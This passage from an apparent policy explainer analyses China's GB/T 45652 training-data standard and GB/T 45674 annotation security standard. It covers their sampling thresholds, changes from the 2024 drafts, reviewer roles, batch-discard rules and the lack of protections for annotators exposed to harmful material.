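An earlier test is harder to reconcile with these thresholds. The assessor samples at least 1,000 items after pre-processing. If any contain illegal and unhealthy information, the provider must already have recorded them and kept them out of training. Taken literally, this rule fails a provider for one missed item. Even if only one item in 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 63% of the time. A set that is 99.9% clean could therefore fail this test, even though a set that is 96% clean could pass the final manual check. The two tests are consistent only if assessors let providers remove the bad items found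 in the sample.

The standard also does not define "risk content" for the final checks. The 2024 draft defined it as the 29 risks that now make up illegal and unhealthy information. The model output tests in GB/T 45654 cover all 31 risks. If assessors also used all 31 for training data, grossly unscientific or unhelpful content would count against the provider too.

### Changes from the 2024 draft

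The published standard is longer and mostly stricter than the draft that CSET translated.

| Subject | April 2024 draft | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| General duties | 5 | 15, of which 4 are optional |
| Harmful content in a source | No limit | At most 5% |
| Sources for each type of data | More than one | At least two, each supplying at least 1% |
| Spot checks of metadata and harmful content | At least 100 samples | At least 1,000 samples |
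| Final manual check | At least 4,000 items, 96% clean | Unchanged |
| Final automated check | At least 10% of data, 98% clean | Unchanged |
| Foreign data | No rule | Reasonable proportion of domestic data |
| Keyword list | Recommended minimum of 10,000 words | Required for text, with no minimum size |
| Annotated data | Must comply with the annotation standard | No such rule |

Some checks became stricter, but the check for intellectual property infringement became looser. The draft required assessors to examine at least 4,000 items in the final data. The published standard drops this check and relies on a sample of 1,000 items after pre-processing.

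The detailed guidance on keyword lists is now in GB/T 45654. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the adopted GB/T 45652 still includes the 10,000-word minimum, but the published text doesn't.

The loss of the link to the annotation standard is harder to explain, because annotated examples are a large part of fine-tuning data. A provider can now pass an assessment under GB/T 45652 without showing that its annotation complies with GB/T 45674. Yi and Yang see weak links between standards as a general problem in China's rules for AI data. They write that the standards cover most stages, from collection to the finished service, but still have gaps in implementation and in how they address risks specific to generative AI.

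## What does GB/T 45674 require of data annotation?

GB/T 45674, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), requires the organiser of the annotation work to secure the annotation platform, write rules for the work, train its staff and check the results. Clauses 5 to 8 set out these requirements, and clause 9 has a test for each of the four areas. The standard is meant to prevent data theft, leaks and poisoning, and to stop models from learning to produce risky content.

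### Kinds of annotation

Functional and safety annotation both come in two formats. Fine-tuning annotation gives the model one response to imitate, while preference annotation scores or ranks several responses, some of which may be deliberately bad. Developers use the bad responses in reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, to make the model less likely to produce similar ones.

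The standard's appendix gives good and bad responses to its pirated-software and Beijing prompts:

| Purpose | Prompt | Acceptable response | Unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How to download pirated software | Declines, explains that this breaks Chinese copyright law, and suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative | Points out that piracy saves a lot of money, warns about viruses and introduces a list of download addresses |
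| Functional | An introduction to Beijing for a traveller | Describes the city's history, landmarks and culture | Calls Beijing the capital, then recommends going to Nanjing instead |

Fine-tuning annotation includes each prompt with only the acceptable response, while preference annotation also includes the bad one. According to a note, the bad piracy response is an infringement of intellectual property, one of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654. According to another note, the bad Nanjing response fails because it is not useful.

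Safety prompts may contain risky content, but the response the model should learn must not. In preference data, only the good response has to be safe. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654 lists fine-tuning on safety annotations as one way developers may make a model's output safer.

### Platforms and premises

The organiser must regularly assess the security of its annotation platform, fix any vulnerabilities and keep records of both. The platform must log what users and the system do, in enough detail to trace how the data were processed. To test this, an assessor performs some typical operations and checks whether the platform logs them accurately.

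If annotators work together at one site, the organiser must mark off a separate area and keep unauthorised people out, for example with door controls. If they work elsewhere, the organiser must secure each person's device and network connection. The standard recommends storing safety annotations separately from other data. Organisers may use generative AI tools to assist annotation, provided the tools comply with the laws on generative AI services.

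### Written rules

The organiser must have separate rules for functional and safety annotation. Both sets must cover the goals, data format, methods and quality measures, and apply to reviewing as well as labelling.

Functional rules must include good and bad examples and show annotators how to recognise risky prompts, so that they don't write risky responses. Safety rules must explain, with examples, how to respond to such prompts safely. The rules must also cover how to find and correct bad annotations, check results, and respond to security incidents and notify others of them.

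For particular types of data, the annotation rules must follow GB/T 42755-2023, an earlier national standard on labelling data for machine learning. An appendix to GB/T 45674 gives examples of annotation tasks for text, images, audio, video, 3D data and time series. These include marking the sentiment of a text and tracing a moving object in a video.

### Staff

Annotators must complete security training and pass an examination before they start work. The examination covers the law, the annotation rules, the platform, data security and how to recognise risks. The organiser must repeat the training and examination regularly, or when the rules change substantially, and suspend or disqualify anyone who fails. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum length of training.

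The organiser has to assign four roles:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Executor (标注执行人员) | Labels the data |
| Reviewer (标注审核人员) | Checks the labels for quality and safety |
| Arbitrator (标注仲裁人员) | Decides on disputed or inconsistent labels and keeps a record |
| Supervisor (标注监督人员) | Spot-checks the work of people in the other roles and deals with security risks |

Nobody may be both executor and reviewer in the same task. The standard doesn't rule out other combinations, so an executor could in principle arbitrate a dispute over their own label. When annotators leave or lose their qualification over a security problem, the organiser must withdraw their access to the platform and the data.

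### Checking the results

Each safety annotation must have approval from at least one reviewer. The organiser must then verify the results of all annotation work in one of two ways. In manual verification, annotators who did not work on the batch check a random sample. In hybrid verification, software checks the annotations first and people then check its findings, for example by sampling.

The checks cover quality as well as safety. Functional responses must be accurate, useful, up to date, logical and easy to read. Defects include forcing an answer to an unanswerable question and writing in a distinctive personal style when the task doesn't call for it. For every correction, the organiser must record both versions of the label, who wrote each one and when. Someone must then check the corrected version.

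The standard recommends that safety annotations make up at least 3% of all annotations, with at least 200 for each risk. GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, so the minimum for each risk adds up to 6,200 safety annotations. That is more than 3% of the total for any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 annotations.

If a company orders 50,000 annotations for a customer service assistant, the 3% minimum is 1,500 safety items, but the company needs 6,200, or 12.4% of the dataset, to reach 200 for each risk. For one million annotations, the 3% minimum is the larger of the two, at 30,000.

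If more than 5% of the safety annotations in a batch fail the safety check, the organiser must discard the whole batch. For example, if the company's 6,200 safety items form a single batch, it must correct or relabel the failures if there are 310 or fewer, and discard the batch if there are more.

The standard compares the number of failures with the total number of safety annotations, which causes a problem when the organiser checks only a sample. Suppose checkers examine 620 of the 6,200 items and 62 fail. That is 10% of the sample but only 1% of the total, so on a literal reading the batch would pass. Applying the 5% limit to the sample's failure rate makes more sense, but the standard doesn't specify this.

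The organiser must manually spot-check each batch of functional annotations. It must relabel inaccurate content, but a single item of illegal and unhealthy information voids the batch.

The effect of this rule depends on how many items the organiser checks, and the standard sets no minimum sample. If a batch of 10,000 items contains ten illegal ones, a random check of 100 would find at least one about 10% of the time, and a check of 1,000 about 65% of the time. An organiser that checks more items will therefore discard more batches. It can reduce the amount of data it discards by using smaller batches, since the standard doesn't define their size either.

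### What an assessor can enforce

Clause 9 lists 43 expected results in four areas: five for platforms, ten for rules, 12 for staff and 16 for verification. Missing any one result means failing its area, but the standard doesn't combine the four outcomes into an overall verdict.

The expected results include neither the 3% nor the 200-item minimum. The assessor has to look at the share of safety annotation, but a low share is not a failure. The test does require safety annotations to cover the main risks in GB/T 45654, which on a literal reading means that 31 items, one for each risk, would be enough. The 5% limit is compulsory and does appear in the expected results.

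The chapter on annotation in GB/T 45654 contains none of these three figures. It requires reviewers to approve every safety annotation and separates labelling from reviewing, but it doesn't require arbitrators or supervisors. A provider that follows only that chapter could therefore fail to meet GB/T 45674.

### Changes from the 2024 draft

CSET's translation of the April 2024 draft shows how the requirements changed before publication.

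| Subject | April 2024 draft | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety annotation | At least 30% of fine-tuning annotation | At least 3% of all annotation |
| Recommended number for each risk | None | At least 200 |
| Annotation platforms | Secure, preferably Chinese-made | Secure, with no preference on origin |
| Roles in a task | One per person | Labelling and reviewing separate |
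| Sensitive personal information in the data | Check for it and anonymise it | No such clause |
| Data after a task ends | Dispose of them under the contract, or delete sensitive data as the law requires | No such clause |
| Limit on failed safety annotations | 5% | Unchanged |
| Testing of annotators | Interviews or questions for a random selection | Review of training, examination and work records |

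The published standard cut the recommended minimum share of safety items from 30% to 3% but added a minimum for each risk. As a result, it recommends fewer safety items than the draft for large fine-tuning datasets and more for those below about 20,667 annotations. For one million annotations, the recommended minimum fell from 300,000 safety items to 30,000. For 10,000, it rose from 3,000 to 6,200.

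The change to the roles makes small projects easier to staff. Under the draft, a task that used all four roles needed at least four people. Two people could now share the roles, although manual verification also needs someone who did not work on the batch.

Neither the published standard nor the available accounts of the consultation explain these changes. The lead drafter's revision plans, as SESEC describes them, did not mention the share of safety annotation, the origin of platforms or the separation of roles.

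### Use in later documents

The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce's *Compliance guidelines on data labeling for artificial intelligence* (2025) builds on the standard more directly than the other later guides that cite it. This draft covers AI annotation in general and repeats almost word for word the standard's list of details to record for each correction.

The guide is stricter than GB/T 45674 in some respects. It separates the posts of annotator, reviewer, re-inspector and final inspector, and it sets sample sizes for inspections, which GB/T 45674 does not. The first inspection covers all the data, the second at least 30% of the most sensitive data and 15% of the next level, and the final one at least 5%. Labels must be at least 98% accurate. Annotators can do work with low secrecy requirements remotely if virtual desktops and monitoring software replace door controls.

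The drafting note from CECC, as the association is also known, names GB/T 45674 as a basis for the guide and a source of its terms. But the note's survey of existing standards describes GB/T 45674 as still open for comment, though it had been published months earlier. The note lists 28 drafting units. Two of them, Ant Group and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, also helped draft GB/T 45674.

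CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), which summarises its translations of China's generative AI standards, calls the labelling and sampling procedures rigorous. CSET had the same doubts about compliance with these standards in general as it had about compliance with GB/T 45654. For annotation, "rigorous" describes the record-keeping better than the sampling, because GB/T 45674 sets no sample sizes.

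### Pay, hours and harmful material

GB/T 45674 has no requirements on annotators' pay, working hours or psychological health, and the clauses of the 2024 draft had none either. Its workplace rules deal with access and security. Under the test, executors should finish their work on time, but there is no limit on their hours.

Safety annotation exposes people to harmful material by design. Annotators handle at least 200 items for each risk, or 1,600 for the eight risks in the first group of GB/T 45654's list, which include terrorism, violence and pornography. For preference data, they may also have to write or rank harmful responses. GB/T 45674 doesn't require counselling, breaks, rotation or a right to decline such work.

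The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce's draft guide does little to fill the gap. It requires a mental health assessment only for annotators on highly confidential work, as part of vetting that also includes political and criminal record checks. It has platforms monitor how often and when each account annotates, to detect unusual activity rather than to limit hours. Its model contract covers what the client pays the annotation company, but not what the company pays its annotators.

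Annotators' pay and hours are arguably outside the scope of a security standard. The effects of harmful material on them are closer to its subject, because distressed or exhausted annotators may misjudge the content the standard relies on them to recognise.
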